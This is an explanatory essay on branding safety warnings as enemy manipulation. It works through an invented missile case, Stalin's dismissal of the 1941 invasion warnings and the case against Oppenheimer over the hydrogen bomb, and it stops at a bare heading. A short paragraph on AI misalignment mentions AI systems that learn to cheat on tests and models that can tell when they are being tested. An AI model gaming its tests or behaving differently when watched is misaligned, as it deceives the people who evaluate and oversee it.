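# Branding safety warnings as enemy manipulation meant to slow one's own side

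## What does it mean to call a warning enemy manipulation?

When states are rivals, someone who warns of a danger in their own side's weapons, plans or technology may be told that the warning is enemy manipulation. Leaders in both dictatorships and democracies have given this answer, in war and in peace, and recently in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). The answer leaves much unclear, as an invented example shows. An engineer at a missile works tests forty guidance units in the cold, and three fail. She writes to the defence minister that the missile endangers the troops who will fire it, and she asks for a six-month halt to deployment. The minister replies that her report helps the enemy.

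He may mean any of four things. He may think that the enemy invented the fault and planted the story, which is an origin claim, or that the enemy pays or directs the engineer, which is a sponsorship claim. He may accept that she works only for her employer but object that enemy newspapers are now spreading her report, which is an amplification claim. Or he may mean only that the enemy would gain from a six-month halt, whoever asked for it, which is a benefit claim. A benefit claim can be true even if the engineer is honest and her report is entirely accurate. If an origin claim is true, the report usually gives no reason to believe the fault exists, because a made-up story is true only by luck.

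### What would establish each charge

Intelligence analysts use "attribution" to mean finding out who conducts or sponsors a hidden operation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide to the evidence, published jointly by a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre. It sorts evidence into technical traces (website records, server addresses, payments), behaviour (how accounts post and repost) and context (content, timing, who gains). The guide was written for Russian online campaigns, but most of its questions also suit older cases with paper archives.

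To establish an origin claim, an investigator has to follow the story back to its first appearance and find the foreign state there. Smith and colleagues describe a fabricated report that Ukrainian authorities had forcibly deported children to Spain. Analysts traced it to the website of a foundation established by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The site's registration concealed its owner's name, and about 1,700 other sites shared its server address. Many harmless websites have the same features, and Smith and colleagues concede that no single detail of this kind proves a link to a state. Their confidence comes from the combination, above all from the known tie to Prigozhin. In the engineer's case, the dates would matter most. If her test log is older than any foreign mention of the fault, and a second laboratory can make the units fail again, the origin claim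 is wrong.

A claim that the enemy sponsored a warning needs evidence of money, contracts or instructions. Smith and colleagues say financial records give some of the clearest links, but investigators often cannot get them without help from a company or the police. "The enemy is behind her" also covers a wide range of relationships. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that the security scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. Near the bottom, a government knows about an operation and ignores it. The higher levels, in ascending order, are encouraging the operation, shaping it through informal contacts, coordinating it with covert help, and ordering it through proxies. At the top, the government's own staff carry it out. An admiring editorial about the engineer in the rival's state newspaper would count as encouragement at most, while a monthly payment with a list of talking points would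 rank much higher.

In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers part of this subject. People who do political work in the country for a "foreign principal" must register and disclose that work, unless an exemption applies. The principal may be a foreign government, political party or company, or a private person abroad. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act describe its central purpose as transparency, so that the public knows the source of a message when judging it. A willful violation can bring five years in prison. Registration does not forbid the work, and no official has to decide whether the message is true.

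Nor does a foreign grant by itself require registration under FARA, according to ICNL (2026), a legal organisation that advises nonprofits and wants a narrower law. The usual test is whether someone acts at the order or request of the foreign principal, or under its direction or control. In March 2024 the Justice Department told one American nonprofit that it could take a foreign grant without registering, because the work served the group's own objectives and the funder had no significant influence over it. But the Act does not define words such as "request", and ICNL warns that registration can stigmatise groups that act independently. The Department's targets have also changed, from Nazi propaganda during the Second World War to alleged communists in the McCarthy era, including the civil rights activist W.E.B. Du Bois. A FARA filing is therefore good evidence of a relationship, but a prosecution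 or a rumour of one is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Amplification is often easier to observe. Analysts look for accounts that publish identical wording within minutes of each other, or for state outlets that repeatedly cover the same story. They also have to show who runs the accounts. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for replacement websites. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if at least two technical markers matched, such as a shared server address and visitor-tracking account. After mapping a network, analysts can check whether it is pushing a particular warning, and whether it began before or after people at home did. They still need to measure its share of the audience, because a claim of amplification can be true but matter little, as it would if foreign accounts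 wrote two of every hundred posts about the missile.

The benefit claim requires an estimate of how the balance between the two countries would change if the minister heeded the engineer, compared with what would happen if he did not. It doesn't require evidence about the engineer herself. Speakers tend to leave out the second half of the comparison. The enemy would gain from a six-month halt, but it would also gain from facing an army whose missiles fail in winter. A minister who has compared the two and still thinks the halt favours the enemy has a serious policy argument, but not evidence about who wrote the letter or why.

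### How a benefit claim becomes an origin claim

In practice, people blur the four charges. In the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development, Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, summed up one set of American accusations as describing psy-ops "backed by—or at least benefiting—the Chinese government". This phrase treats sponsorship and benefit as if they differed only in degree. The word "psy-op" makes the two easier to confuse. Siegel explains that the US military uses it for planned activities that aim to shape the attitudes and behaviour of people abroad, while people online use it for almost any statement that seems to them inauthentic and in some group's interest. Listeners can therefore take the word in its military sense when the speaker meant the looser one.

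Decades earlier, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the habits of mind behind this reasoning in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He proposed that when another state's action hurts us, we tend to conclude that it meant to hurt us. He also proposed that we see rivals as more centralised and coordinated than they are, partly because we see their finished policies but not the muddle behind them. He added in a note that Soviet leaders seemed to hold an extreme version of this view, in which nothing is accidental. Together, these habits make it easy to follow how the minister could conclude that a clever and disciplined enemy must have arranged the request for a halt, since the halt would help that enemy.

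Further evidence may not correct him because, according to Jervis's last hypothesis, people overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit other theories equally well. Before the German invasion of Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships on the way. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' early course as confirmation, though it fit an invasion equally well. The attack surprised them. Similarly, an enemy broadcast praising the engineer is what one would expect whether the enemy had written her report or merely read it.

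Jervis illustrated his hypotheses with historical examples but did not measure how common these errors are. A related tendency has some experimental support. Goldsmiths' *Intention seekers* reports a study in which people read sentences about ambiguous actions, and those who more often took the actions as deliberate were somewhat more inclined to endorse conspiracy theories. The researcher, Rob Brotherton, called the trend small but reliable. It is too small to explain why any particular minister suspects manipulation.

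The minister also has a plainer motive, which is to avoid dealing with the engineer's finding. A benefit claim is easy to make, since almost any costly precaution helps a competitor somewhere, but it leaves the finding in place and he still has to deal with it. An origin claim would relieve him of that, if he could prove one. By hinting at the origin claim and retreating to the benefit claim when someone asks for proof, he can get much of the effect of the accusation without having to support it. Investigators give less weight to who benefits. Smith and colleagues list eighteen things that an analyst might need to show to tie an operation to a state, including benefit to that state's interests, a direct financial connection and direct command.

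### The factual claim and the demand

The minister's reply also blurs together the factual claim in the engineer's letter, that three of forty units failed in the cold, and its demand that the army halt deployment for six months. The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), points out that the verb "warn" can be used for either. Warning someone that a bull is about to charge tells them how things are, while warning them to stay away tries to get them to do something. A warning can do both at once. For Searle, a statement has to match the world, so anyone can check whether it is true, whereas a demand is an attempt to make the world match the words. People can obey a demand, refuse it or think it foolish, but it cannot be false.

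Meeting the demand can shift relative power even when nobody doubts the factual claim. Suppose the minister's country will deploy its missile in March and its rival will deploy a similar one in September. A six-month halt would erase that lead whether three units failed or none did. The minister can therefore accept the finding and reject the halt. He might keep the missile out of cold regions while the works replaces the units, or propose that both countries wait. He can reasonably consider the enemy's gain when deciding how to respond to the demand, but he makes a mistake if he treats it as a reason to doubt the test results.

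Delay is risky in a rivalry because the other side need not stop. International relations scholars connect this to the "security dilemma", which NonZero Newsletter explains with reference to Jervis. A country arms for its own defence, its neighbour sees a greater threat and arms in turn, and the first country then has new reason to continue. A government cannot assume that pausing will calm its rival, which may use the time to catch up or may suspect a trick. How risky a delay is depends on the size of the lead, whether the two sides can check each other's restraint, and how much harm the reported fault would do if the country pressed on.

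### Some terms

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. An honest mistake does not qualify, and neither does an accurate test report that a hostile broadcaster reads out. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often covert, by a state or its proxies to shape opinion abroad. The Soviet term was "active measures". Such an operation can use disinformation, but it can also use true stories and sincere people, some of whom may not know they are taking part.

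A provocation is an act or message meant to trick a state into a step that harms it. For example, a false report of an imminent attack might lead a government to mobilise its army too early and give its neighbour an excuse for war. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary for US intelligence agencies, defines the term more narrowly, as an operation by armed forces whose main purpose is to draw a response, create a sense of threat or contest control of an area. The broader meaning matters more for warnings, because a leader who fears a trick may mistake an accurate message for a provocation.

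An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Some researchers define misalignment by the system's goals and others by its behaviour, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the definitions share a core idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. Training is one source of the problem. Developers cannot write down exactly what they value, so they reward a system for something they can measure, and the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence of such cheating, and of models that can tell when someone is testing them. It also judges the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether, and how, today's systems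 would develop into ones that escape human control. The engineer has three broken units on her bench, but a warning about misalignment often combines a fault that researchers have observed with a forecast that they cannot yet test.

### When the charge is correct

Foreign states do run influence operations on a large scale. EEAS (2026), the European Union diplomatic service's report on foreign information manipulation, says that such efforts targeted more than a hundred countries in 2025. The service detected 540 incidents that year, according to China Observers' *Europe’s Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*. These figures cover many kinds of manipulation, so they cannot show how often a safety warning turns out to be enemy work. They do show that a minister's suspicion of foreign involvement is not absurd, so the accusation has to be tested, and his critics cannot answer it merely by deploring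 it.

A test rarely ends in certainty. Smith and colleagues advise analysts to give each finding a confidence level, which may differ within one case. An analyst may be highly confident that a government runs its official account but much less sure that it runs the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts. Following this advice, the minister could say that enemy newspapers are certainly spreading the engineer's report, that he has no evidence that anyone pays her, and that a second laboratory is retesting the guidance units.

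## Why did Stalin treat accurate warnings of invasion as a British provocation?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries had signed a non-aggression pact. By one count, the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had received 87 separate, credible warnings (Steury, 2006, reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy). Stalin dismissed one after another as disinformation or provocation, and he suspected Britain above all. He was wrong, though he had better grounds for suspicion than the minister in the missile example.

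### Britain's motive

After France fell in June 1940, Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany. A German-Soviet war would pull German troops and aircraft eastward, so the claim that Britain would benefit from one was true. Some German officials also believed this. In April 1941 Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior civil servant at the German Foreign Office, argued against attacking the Soviet Union partly because it would give Britain new moral strength. His memorandum is in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a collection of German diplomatic papers.

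Stalin also believed that Hitler would not turn east before he had beaten Britain. Germany had fought on two fronts in the First World War and lost, and Burden suggests in *An Analysis of why Stalin is to Blame for the German Invasion* that Stalin expected Hitler to have learned from this. If Hitler had no reason to attack in 1941, someone else must have had a reason to say that he would, and Britain had an obvious one. A false warning might even provoke a war, because if the Red Army mobilised in alarm, Germany might strike first and Britain would gain an ally.

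Moscow had made a similar accusation a year earlier. According to the Evening Post's *Soviet Attack* (1940), Moscow radio said in July 1940 that the British press was lying when it described Soviet defences as a precaution against Germany, and that British and French staffs had been perfecting plans to attack the Soviet Union. The claim about attack plans had some basis, because Britain and France had studied bombing the Soviet oilfields in the Caucasus early that year. *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* (Haslam, 2000) mentions older reasons for mistrust, including the Allied intervention against the Bolsheviks in 1918 and 1919.

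All this gave Stalin good reason to be wary of anything that came from London. But Soviet spies in Berlin, Prague and Tokyo were also reporting German preparations, and Britain's motive alone could not explain their reports. British intelligence would also have had to deceive the spies or their informants.

### The warnings, March to June 1941

General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), took that step on 20 March 1941. The Presidential Library's *March*, an index of Russian archives, confirms the date. He opened a summary of his agents' reports by stating that most reports of a war that spring came from Anglo-American sources, who wanted to worsen relations between Moscow and Berlin. He then passed on some good information, including that Germany would attack in three groups between 15 May and 15 June. Yet he concluded that war would come only after Germany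 had defeated Britain, and that talk of an inevitable war that spring was disinformation. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book, describes him dismissing such warnings as the work of British or German intelligence. Golikov had gone from claiming that Britain would benefit from the warnings to claiming that Britain was a source of them. In his conclusions he relied on Britain's motive, and he named no British officer who had planted a story and no Soviet agent who had believed one.

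Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not suit Stalin's views, and he had his own motive for doing so. Stalin had dismissed Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, who insisted on telling him the truth and was shot by firing squad in October 1941. Steury remarks that Golikov prospered.

On 3 April, two weeks after Golikov's summary, Winston Churchill sent a warning by telegram to Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, to deliver personally to Stalin. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941), it said that Germany had been moving tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland but had stopped because of a revolt in Serbia. Britain knew this from reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, but Churchill would not tell Stalin that. In a second telegram, also at the Churchill Archives Centre, he suggested that Stalin should start defensive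 preparations and court allies. The warning reached the Soviet government only around 19 April. Churchill complains of the exasperating delay in *Sovjets Nemesis*, the Swedish text of a chapter from his memoirs.

The warnings were accurate, but Stalin could not check where the information came from, and the advice that went with it would have drawn him towards Britain. An honest warning would therefore have looked to him much like a British trick.

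Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, was less discreet than Churchill. On 24 April the German naval attaché there reported, citing an Italian diplomat, that Cripps was predicting war on 22 June. The attaché called such rumours manifestly absurd. Hitler did not settle on that date until 30 April, so if Cripps did name it, he was right by chance.

On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party, flew alone to Scotland to propose peace. This gave Stalin a different reason to fear Britain, which might now come to terms with Hitler and leave Germany free to attack in the east. On 2 June Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet interior ministry, sent Stalin a detailed description of the German deployments and concluded that a German attack would probably follow an agreement between Germany and Britain. Truman Anderson (2000) quotes the report in a review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand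 Delusion*, a study of Stalin's decisions based on Soviet and Western archives. Anderson adds that British officials did try to heighten Soviet fears of such a peace after the Hess flight.

That deception can only have made honest British warnings harder to believe. It also left Stalin with a theory that almost no evidence could count against, because he could take a British warning as an attempt to drag him into the war and British silence as a sign of a possible deal with Hitler.

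Richard Sorge, a GRU agent working in Tokyo as a German journalist, got his information from the German embassy there. Burden lists a report of war preparations from November 1940, a telegram of 5 May 1941 that predicted an invasion in mid-June, and another of 15 May that predicted it for 20 to 22 June. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Lost Chance"), objects that Sorge's published telegrams contain many inaccurate and contradictory statements, and that Sorge unwittingly passed on German disinformation. Meltyukhov also argues that Stalin was planning to attack Germany. Most of the other historians cited here reject that view, but the objection to Sorge doesn't depend on it. The objection also doesn't support the theory of a British plot, since Sorge's informants were Germans.

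By June the rumours were so common that the Soviet government answered them in public. Moscow radio broadcast a statement by the news agency TASS on 13 June, and the newspaper *Pravda* printed it the next day. *Moscow's Denial*, a press report of the time held by Papers Past, shows that TASS linked the rumours to Cripps's return to London. TASS blamed them on forces hostile to both the Soviet Union and Germany that were anxious to spread the war. It also said that Germany had made no demands and was keeping to the pact, according to the text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear*. Berlin did not reply publicly. The statement is weak evidence of what Stalin believed, because a government may issue such a denial to reassure a rival or to draw a reply from it.

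On 16 June a message arrived from the Berlin station of the NKGB, the state security service. Its source was Harro Schulze-Boysen, an anti-Nazi officer in the German Air Ministry, code-named Starshina. Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of the service, sent the report to Stalin, who called in Merkulov and its intelligence chief, Pavel Fitin, the next day. According to Fitin (2015), in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, Stalin asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin replied that he was a well-informed German who shared Soviet ideas and whose word they had no reason to doubt. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and told them to go.

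Fitin's account should be treated with some caution. He wrote it in 1970 for an anniversary of the intelligence service, and he remembered the message as naming 22 June, whereas Burden describes it as warning that the attack could come at any time. But there is other evidence of Stalin's reaction. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson recalls a note Stalin wrote on an agent's report about a week before the war, calling the man a disinformer in coarse language. Stalin does not say in either account who he thought was responsible for the deception.

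Warnings continued until the eve of the invasion. On 20 June a coded telegram from Sofia gave 21 or 22 June as the possible date of the attack, according to the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. On the evening of 21 June a German soldier, Alfred Liskow, crossed the border and told Soviet guards that the attack would begin at dawn. General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, wrote in his memoirs that when he reported a deserter that evening, Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict.

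Stalin then allowed Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, to put the border troops on alert. Their directive went out after midnight. It warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June and ordered the troops not to respond to provocations. The Germans attacked a few hours later.

### The case for Stalin's doubt

Each time a predicted date passed without an attack, the next warning became harder for Stalin to believe. On 29 December 1940 the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March. A GRU report of 9 March gave April or May instead, and the period Golikov predicted began on 15 May. Burden argues that the false alarms encouraged Stalin to think he could put off war until 1942. Some of these warnings may have been honest, since Churchill's chapter recounts that Hitler postponed Barbarossa twice,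 but Stalin could not easily tell a postponed attack from an invented one.

Even the better reports mixed truth with error. The attaché's source was right that Hitler had made a decision, but said that Germany expected to defeat Britain first, a mistake that supported what Stalin already believed. As Meltyukhov points out, Hitler's directive of 18 December required Germany to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over.

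Germany could not hide an army of that size, so it invented an innocent explanation for the troops. German military reports kept describing an imminent invasion of England long after Hitler had postponed it indefinitely in September 1940. The story was that the divisions in Poland were sheltering from British bombers and drawing attention away from the real preparations. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly gave Stalin this explanation and his word of honour that Germany would not attack. According to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew* (2005), the letters also warned that rogue German units might invade against Hitler's wishes. If Stalin believed that, he had a reason not to fire back even after the first shots.

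The letters are disputed. Murphy found them in published Russian sources, and according to HistoryNet they supposedly belong to a longer correspondence that has not survived. The reviewer thought Murphy's brief discussion of them raised more questions than it answered. Steury accepts that some will doubt them but finds them hard to dismiss outright. Stalin's doubt can be explained without the letters, because German officials spread the same cover story by other routes.

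Some of the German reassurance was sincere. Stalin believed that Germany's leaders were split between a war party and a peace party, and Times Higher Education's *Hitler's ideal war weapon*, a review of Gorodetsky, says that a sort of peace party did exist. It included the German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, who told Hitler in person on 28 April that he could not believe the Soviet Union would ever attack Germany. Schulenburg wanted peace, but he had no influence over the decision, and Soviet officials who trusted his good faith learned nothing about Hitler's plans.

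Finally, the count of 87 warnings has no matching count of false or reassuring reports. Meltyukhov complains that editors have tended to publish intelligence that later events confirmed, partly to show that the agents did their job. Readers of these collections therefore see a much clearer picture than Stalin did.

### Murphy, Gorodetsky and Whaley

Historians disagree about how much of the failure this confusion explains. Murphy thinks it explains very little. In his view, Soviet intelligence served Stalin well, and Stalin rejected sound reports because of his personality, his errors of judgement and the system he had built. Steury agrees but thinks Murphy is too quick to count everything as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

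Gorodetsky gives the confusion more weight. He describes Stalin's policy as rational and level-headed, and shows that Stalin's best-placed informants often combined accurate troop reports with reassuring predictions, as Beria did. But he too blames Stalin for the army's lack of readiness and for a climate of fear that distorted what subordinates told him. Haslam thinks this fear undermines the claim that the policy was rational, because a leader who shot his own intelligence officers and whose staff were afraid to contradict him was not making decisions in any normal way. He also cites a message from Stalin in October 1942, when Britain and the Soviet Union had been allies for over a year. It said that Churchill seemed to want the Soviet Union defeated so that he could come to terms with Germany. This suggests that Stalin's suspicion of Britain did not depend on the confusion of 1941.

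Barton Whaley's *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) is older, and Steury notes that Whaley had far less access to Soviet documents than Murphy. Whaley argued that Stalin was misled more than confused, because German deception had encouraged him to expect an ultimatum before any attack. British newspapers helped to spread this idea. A London dispatch of 16 June, Papers Past's *Pressure on Soviet*, repeats a report that Germany was demanding huge supplies of oil and wheat under its own supervision. Someone who expected demands first could accept every report of German troops on the border and still think there was time to negotiate.

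Whaley's account best explains Stalin's calm about the troops, but not why he blamed Britain. Haslam's picture of a long-standing obsession, reinforced by British conduct after the Hess flight, explains that more convincingly.

### Evidence that did not depend on Britain

Stalin could have tested the British theory by looking only at evidence that could not have come from London. Much of this was physical evidence of German preparations, which British agents could have spread rumours about but could not have created. The Soviet station in Prague reported German formations and equipment moving towards the border, and other agents in Eastern Europe noticed that the Germans were stockpiling weapons and Russian phrase books. In May Golikov himself told his superiors that the number of German divisions on the border had risen from 70 to 107, although he still expected Germany's next operations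 to be against the British in Gibraltar, North Africa and the Near East.

Counting troops does not show what they are for, and the German cover story offered an explanation for the divisions. Soviet estimates could also be badly wrong. Meltyukhov notes that at the end of 1938 the GRU estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, more than twice the number it actually had eight months later.

That explanation accounted less well for the overflights. On 21 April the Soviet government complained that German aircraft had crossed the border 80 times between 27 March and 18 April. One had landed near Rovno, in western Ukraine, carrying a camera, exposed film and a torn map of Soviet districts. Photographs of Ukraine would have been of little use to an air force preparing to invade England. Stalin might have seen the flights as pressure before an ultimatum, but he could hardly have believed that the British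 had invented them.

Captured agents also provided evidence of a coming invasion. Weapons and Warfare describes German saboteurs who had orders to report to any German unit on Soviet territory if German troops crossed the frontier before they returned. Deserters such as Liskow were weaker evidence, since Germany could have sent them, so Stalin's question to Zhukov was reasonable. But by asking it, he had abandoned the British theory and was now suspecting German generals.

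The dates also counted against the theory. Sorge's first report and the attaché's message of December 1940 were both months older than Churchill's telegram, so the telegram cannot have been their source. British rumours could have reached Berlin earlier by another route, but Golikov did not identify one in his conclusions. Each kind of evidence had an innocent explanation on its own, but together they fitted a German plan to attack, or at least to threaten an attack, far better than they fitted British deception.

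### What limited precautions would have cost

Stalin feared that any visible preparation would give Hitler an excuse to attack. This was a serious argument against full mobilisation. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 had led Germany to declare war within days, and Stalin knew how poorly the Red Army had performed against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Gorodetsky concludes that even with hindsight it is hard to find a safe alternative for Stalin, and that a pre-emptive strike would at best have softened the German blow. Truman Anderson thinks Stalin had more room for manoeuvre, at least in his dealings with Britain.

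Commanders could, however, have taken steps far short of a pre-emptive strike, such as camouflaging and scattering their aircraft, or keeping the guns in the old frontier fortifications until the new line was ready. When the attack came, the new fortified regions had only 34 percent of the officers they needed, and builders had finished half of the planned works. These steps would have taken labour and disrupted training, but they threatened nobody and could have stayed largely secret. Meltyukhov finds that the Soviet Union hid most of its military measures of May and June 1941 from Germany, including, on Burden's account, a covert movement of troops to the west that Stalin had reluctantly approved.

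Firing on German reconnaissance planes carried more risk, but the Soviet government had already set conditions for doing so. In March 1940 it ordered border troops to hold their fire only as long as such flights were infrequent, and it cited that condition in its April 1941 complaint to Berlin. Stalin let the flights continue anyway. Burden reports that Murphy considers this probably Stalin's greatest single mistake of the period.

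Stalin's restraint also did not stop Germany from claiming a grievance. On 23 April the German High Command was already calling Soviet flights over the German side of the border conscious provocation, and it said its reinforcements in the east were a response to Soviet ones. When the Soviet ambassador protested about German overflights on 21 June, Weizsäcker replied that Soviet planes were the ones committing wholesale violations. The next morning German aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground, and German armies later encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops near the frontier.

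## How did advice against the hydrogen bomb become evidence of disloyalty?

Stalin distrusted warnings from a foreign government with interests of its own, but officials in the American and British atomic bomb project came to distrust scientists they had recruited themselves. The best known was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed and built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he and seven colleagues advised the US government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Five years later a security board cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason for denying him access to secret information.

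### Bohr's warning in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the bomb project. He warned that an arms race would follow the war unless Britain and the United States told the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and sought an agreement to control it. He made this case to Churchill in May 1944 and to President Franklin Roosevelt in August.

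Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, New York, on 18 September and rejected the idea of informing the world. In their note of the conversation, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

They had some grounds for concern. Bohr had been in contact about the project with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no part in it, and the Soviet Union had invited Bohr to visit. But Bohr had declined the invitation, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush's account of a White House meeting a few days after Hyde Park. Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, both spoke up for Bohr at that meeting. The next day Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the head of the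 bomb project. Both men saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet, Bush reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

Soviet intelligence did later try to get information about the bomb from Bohr. Beria reported on these efforts to Stalin in November 1945 (*Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, 1945). Bohr's answers to his Soviet visitor added little to the official history the US government had published that August. Churchill was right that Moscow would take an interest in Bohr, but this had no bearing on whether an arms race was coming.

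### What the advisers said in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted to respond with an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super". An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, whereas a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones and can be far more powerful. The AEC asked its nine scientific advisers for their opinion, and eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting.

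The General Advisory Committee (1949) first considered whether the bomb could be built. In the design then known, the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the designers expected to need tritium, a scarcer form that fuses more easily, to start the reaction. Nobody knew whether this would work. The committee thought that further theory could not settle the question and that no experiment short of a full test would help much. Even so, it gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

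If the ignition problem could be solved, the bomb's power would have no built-in limit, because its makers could keep adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a version small enough for an aircraft to carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and would devastate hundreds of square miles. No one could confine that damage to a military target. The advisers therefore thought using it would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. They were also unsure whether it would cost less than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

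In the same report they urged the AEC to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and to study new plants for making bomb material and better use of low-grade ores, so they were not proposing disarmament. They also strongly favoured "boosters", which use a little tritium to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

All eight opposed an all-out effort on the Super, but they disagreed about how firmly the country should renounce it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that the United States should never produce such a bomb. They argued that its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by arguing that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets. They added that if the Soviets used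 a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super. They also thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, wrote a separate minority annex. They condemned the weapon in stronger moral terms, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. The United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a violation if the work was advanced enough to lead to a test, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if another country broke the pledge.

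A president could accept the committee's technical doubts and still want the bomb as insurance. On 31 January 1950 Harry Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Two days later British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. His arrest gave anyone who suspected another spy among the bomb's designers a real example to cite.

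The technical doubts were justified. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others in 1950 indicated that the existing design needed far more tritium than its supporters had hoped and would probably fail even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different arrangement, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignites, so that the fuel burns much more readily. Oppenheimer stopped objecting on technical grounds, and he later testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, abridged hearing transcript, ed. Polenberg, 2002). The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

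### From policy advice to a charge of espionage

William Borden, a lawyer, had been executive director of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. While there, he arranged for a history of the hydrogen bomb programme, mainly to find out who had delayed it. It identified Oppenheimer as a primary cause of the delay, according to an online history that shares Polenberg's title, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Borden, who had by then left government, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover on 7 November 1953 that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent.

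In *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*, Borden (1953) began with Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations before 1942, and his false statements to security officers. He then turned to Oppenheimer's advice. Oppenheimer had supported work on the hydrogen bomb until Hiroshima and opposed it afterwards. Borden added that Oppenheimer had used his influence against every postwar effort to expand production of atomic bomb material. He concluded from all this that Oppenheimer had probably spied for the Soviets and had since acted "under a Soviet directive" in influencing American policy.

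This was a sponsorship claim, but Borden cited no order, payment or message from Moscow about the hydrogen bomb. He inferred the directive from the advice and from Oppenheimer's past. A loyal physicist who thought the design poor and the weapon immoral might have given the same advice as a Soviet agent, and seven other people at the October meeting had agreed with Oppenheimer. Borden also suggested that Oppenheimer might have specialised in weapons on Soviet instructions, so both building bombs and opposing them counted against him. The claim about bomb material was wrong, because the 1949 report Oppenheimer signed had recommended studying how to make more.

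The FBI found that Borden had distorted many of his points to make them sound more forceful, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official dismissed the letter as a rehash. On 3 December, President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Polenberg thinks the administration was less worried about Oppenheimer than about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of protecting Communists and would attack the administration if it did nothing.

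### The AEC's charges and the Chevalier approach

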